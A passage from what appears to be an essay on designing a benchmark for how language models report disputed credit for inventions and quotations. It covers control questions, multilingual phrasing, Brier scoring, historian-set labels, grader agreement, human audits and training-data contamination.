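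| Leaning | Who first blamed spinach's reputation on a decimal point? | Probably den Hartog, according to Bender | Stating it as certain, or calling it wide open |
| Open | Who conceived the calculation behind backpropagation? | Ostrowski or Linnainmaa, and who credits each | Naming only one |

The settled cases are controls that test for needless hedging, and they have to look like the disputed ones. If every question beginning "Who invented" were disputed, a model could pass by learning to call all such questions disputed. Some controls should be questions on which web pages disagree but informed people don't, such as whether Hinton invented backpropagation. Others should contain a false premise, such as "When did Einstein define insanity?"

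Each question should appear in several languages, both in an open form and in a form that names two claimants in either order. The open form needs its own score because naming the rivals hides a model's tendency to leave them out. Guey and colleagues found that when a question named a claimant, 84% to 91% of answers included that person. Some of the languages should have no connection to any of the claimants. If Popov appears more often in Russian than in English, comparing both with Hindi can show whether the effect is particular to Russian. The test should also ask some questions in Russian and request the answers in English, to help show whether the language of the question or of the answer makes the difference. Guey and colleagues recommend this as the most informative next experiment.

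A tester can check whether a model counts copies as evidence by supplying the documents. Suppose a model reads a small set of pages and gives a 60% probability that the credit belongs to Linnainmaa. The tester then adds three reworded copies of one of the pages that credit him, and the probability should stay at 60%. In a separate run, the tester instead adds three independently researched pages that credit him. If each triples the odds, as in the earlier example, the odds rise from 1.5 to 40.5 and the probability rises to about 98%. A model that goes to 90% in both runs is counting pages. The model must not be able to recognise the added pages by their position or number, so Zhao and colleagues inserted theirs at random and kept the number constant across types of case.

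The last part uses disputes that new documents have since resolved. The model sees only what was available before those documents appeared and gives each claimant a probability. The tester grades these probabilities with the Brier score. Historians who have not heard how the dispute ended could read the same material and give their own probabilities, and their average score would show how much of the model's error was avoidable. The set needs failed challenges as well as successful ones. For example, Sutton concluded that Hamblin invented the decimal story, but Bender's earlier versions of it refuted him.

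### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a small test has five settled questions, five disputes that new evidence has since resolved, and five open disputes. Two models answer all 15. Each names the right person for all the settled questions and for three of the five resolved disputes, so both are right on eight of the ten questions with known answers.

Model A gives one name and 95% confidence almost every time, and mentions a rival in only one of the open disputes. Model B gives 95% for four of the five settled questions, but calls the other disputed and gives its answer 60%. It also gives 60% for each resolved dispute and always mentions the rival. It reports four of the five open disputes.

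| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right name, where there is a key | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average squared error, settled questions | 0.003 | 0.034 |
| Average squared error, resolved disputes | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average squared error, all ten | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Real disputes reported | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Settled questions called disputed | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

On the resolved disputes, Model A's two confident mistakes each have a squared error of $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$, compared with $0.6^2 = 0.36$ for Model B's. But Model A has smaller errors on its right answers, so the models' averages differ less than their behaviour does. The bottom two rows show the difference in behaviour more clearly.

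A tester can score dispute reporting with one number by subtracting the rate of invented disputes from the rate of real disputes reported. Model A scores $10\% - 0\% = 10$ points and Model B scores $90\% - 20\% = 70$. A model that called everything disputed would score $100\% - 100\% = 0$, and one that never mentioned a dispute would also score 0.

A single score that gives settled and contested questions equal weight may not suit a particular service. For example, Model A might fail on 90% of contested questions and no settled ones, while Model B fails on 10% of contested questions and 20% of settled ones. If both kinds of failure are equally bad, Model B gives fewer bad answers only when more than a fifth of users' questions are contested. Testers should therefore publish both rates so that developers can weight them by the mix of questions their users ask.

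A real test would need many more cases. With five controls, one mistake changes the measured rate of invented disputes by 20 percentage points. Measuring a rate of around 10% to within 3 points takes about 380 independent controls. Translating 20 questions into 12 languages doesn't produce 240 independent controls, because a model's answers about the same invention tend to be right or wrong together.

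### Who sets the labels

Someone has to classify each dispute as settled, leaning or open, and counting web pages is not a sound way to do it. Guey and colleagues required at least one peer-reviewed source that documented the competing claims. That is a reasonable minimum for including a dispute, but it doesn't show how strong each claim is.

It would be better to have two historians of the subject label each case separately and a third review it, much as Cattan and colleagues did with annotators for CONFLICTS. Parties to a dispute could submit evidence but not vote. Each label should apply to one criterion and include a date, a list of the supporting documents and the names of informed people who disagree. If seven historians in ten call a case open and three say it leans towards one claimant, the benchmark should keep those proportions instead of reporting only the majority view. A model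 that gives the minority's answer hasn't failed in the same way as one that invents a rival claimant.

The form of a question can exclude a claimant. Guey and colleagues point out that their questions asked for a person, while Korea's claim to movable-type printing is tied mainly to the *Jikji*, an early printed book, and the city of Cheongju. The list of acceptable answers should include objects, workshops and groups, or a model could lose marks for giving Korea's strongest evidence.

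Labels also need checking after the first round. In NatConfQA, a reviewer examined 40 questions and accepted 93% of the answers and 92% of the pairs labelled as conflicting. If about 8% of labels are wrong, a gap of two or three points between models means little. An editor should review the labels whenever a new document appears, and keep the old labels so that readers can still interpret earlier results.

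### How far graders agree

Software can grade short answers reliably. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA answers and disagreed with the grader on only two. Grading how an answer handles a dispute is harder. The two models that graded answers for Guey and colleagues nearly always agreed on which claimants an answer named, but agreed only 79.1% of the time on whether to label it an erasure, partial or contested. About four in five of the disagreements were over partial and contested answers.

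High agreement can also be misleading when one kind of answer is rare, as erasures were in that study. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The two models agreed 97.0% of the time on erasures, with a kappa of 0.60. Those figures imply that two graders who assigned labels at random, at the same overall rates, would agree on about 92% of answers ($p_e$). In English the kappa was only 0.42.

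Several narrow questions would work better than one general grade. A grader can record whether the answer names Popov, whether it gives a criterion, whether each date matches the record and whether it says who holds the rival views. A fixed rule then turns these results into a score. To find unclear grading instructions, testers can use the method of Haas and colleagues, who had a model grade each answer ten times at high randomness, then read the answers whose grades varied most. Recurring problems included hedges and answers that challenged the question.

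People have to check the grades too, because two models can share a mistake. Guey and colleagues call this the most important next step for their study. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) included a human audit. Its model judge found that 52.5% of answers resolved a conflict properly, and the adjusted human figure was similar, at 51.2%. Similar totals can still hide individual errors that cancel out. The human annotators agreed least about contradictions, partly because it was unclear whether some answers asserted something or stated it conditionally. An answer such as "If inventing means patenting, it was Marconi" could cause the same difficulty.

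The audit should cover every language and type of case, and the auditors should not know which model wrote each answer. Testers should publish how often two auditors agree with each other and how often the grading model agrees with them. If two historians agree on only 80% of the open cases, a grading model that agrees with one of them 80% of the time may be as good as another historian.

### Questions the model has already seen

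A model may do well because the test was in its training data. Cheng and colleagues reduce this risk by publishing half of their memory questions and keeping the other half private. Kaggle, a data-science platform, runs the evaluations. A much higher score on the public half would suggest that a model had learned the answers. In a test of disputed attributions, the private half needs different disputes, because a model that had learned the answer to a public question about Popov and Marconi could reuse it for a private one.

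Keeping test questions private doesn't help when a model has already learned how a dispute ended, as it may have with Niebuhr and the Serenity Prayer. Testers can first ask about each resolved dispute without supplying any documents. If the model mentions Wygal's diary when asked about the prayer, they should leave that case out of its score. This check will miss some cases, since a model may have learned the conclusion without being able to name the document.

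Another option is to change the names, places and dates but keep the structure of the evidence. For example, the model might read about an invented minister, several unattributed clippings and a student's newsletter, then estimate who wrote a prayer. It can't recall the answer, so its estimate depends on how it weighs the documents. But the disguise also removes famous names like Hinton and Einstein, which models tend to favour, so the test needs both the real and disguised versions. If a model handles the disguised case well but names the famous claimant in the real one, the problem is probably with recall rather than with weighing evidence.

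Search creates a similar difficulty. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, and a model with open web access could likewise look up how a dispute ended. For resolved disputes, testers should switch off live search and supply a fixed set of documents. For open disputes, they can allow live search but should save every page the model retrieves, so that they can tell later whether it overlooked a rival or never found a page that mentioned one.
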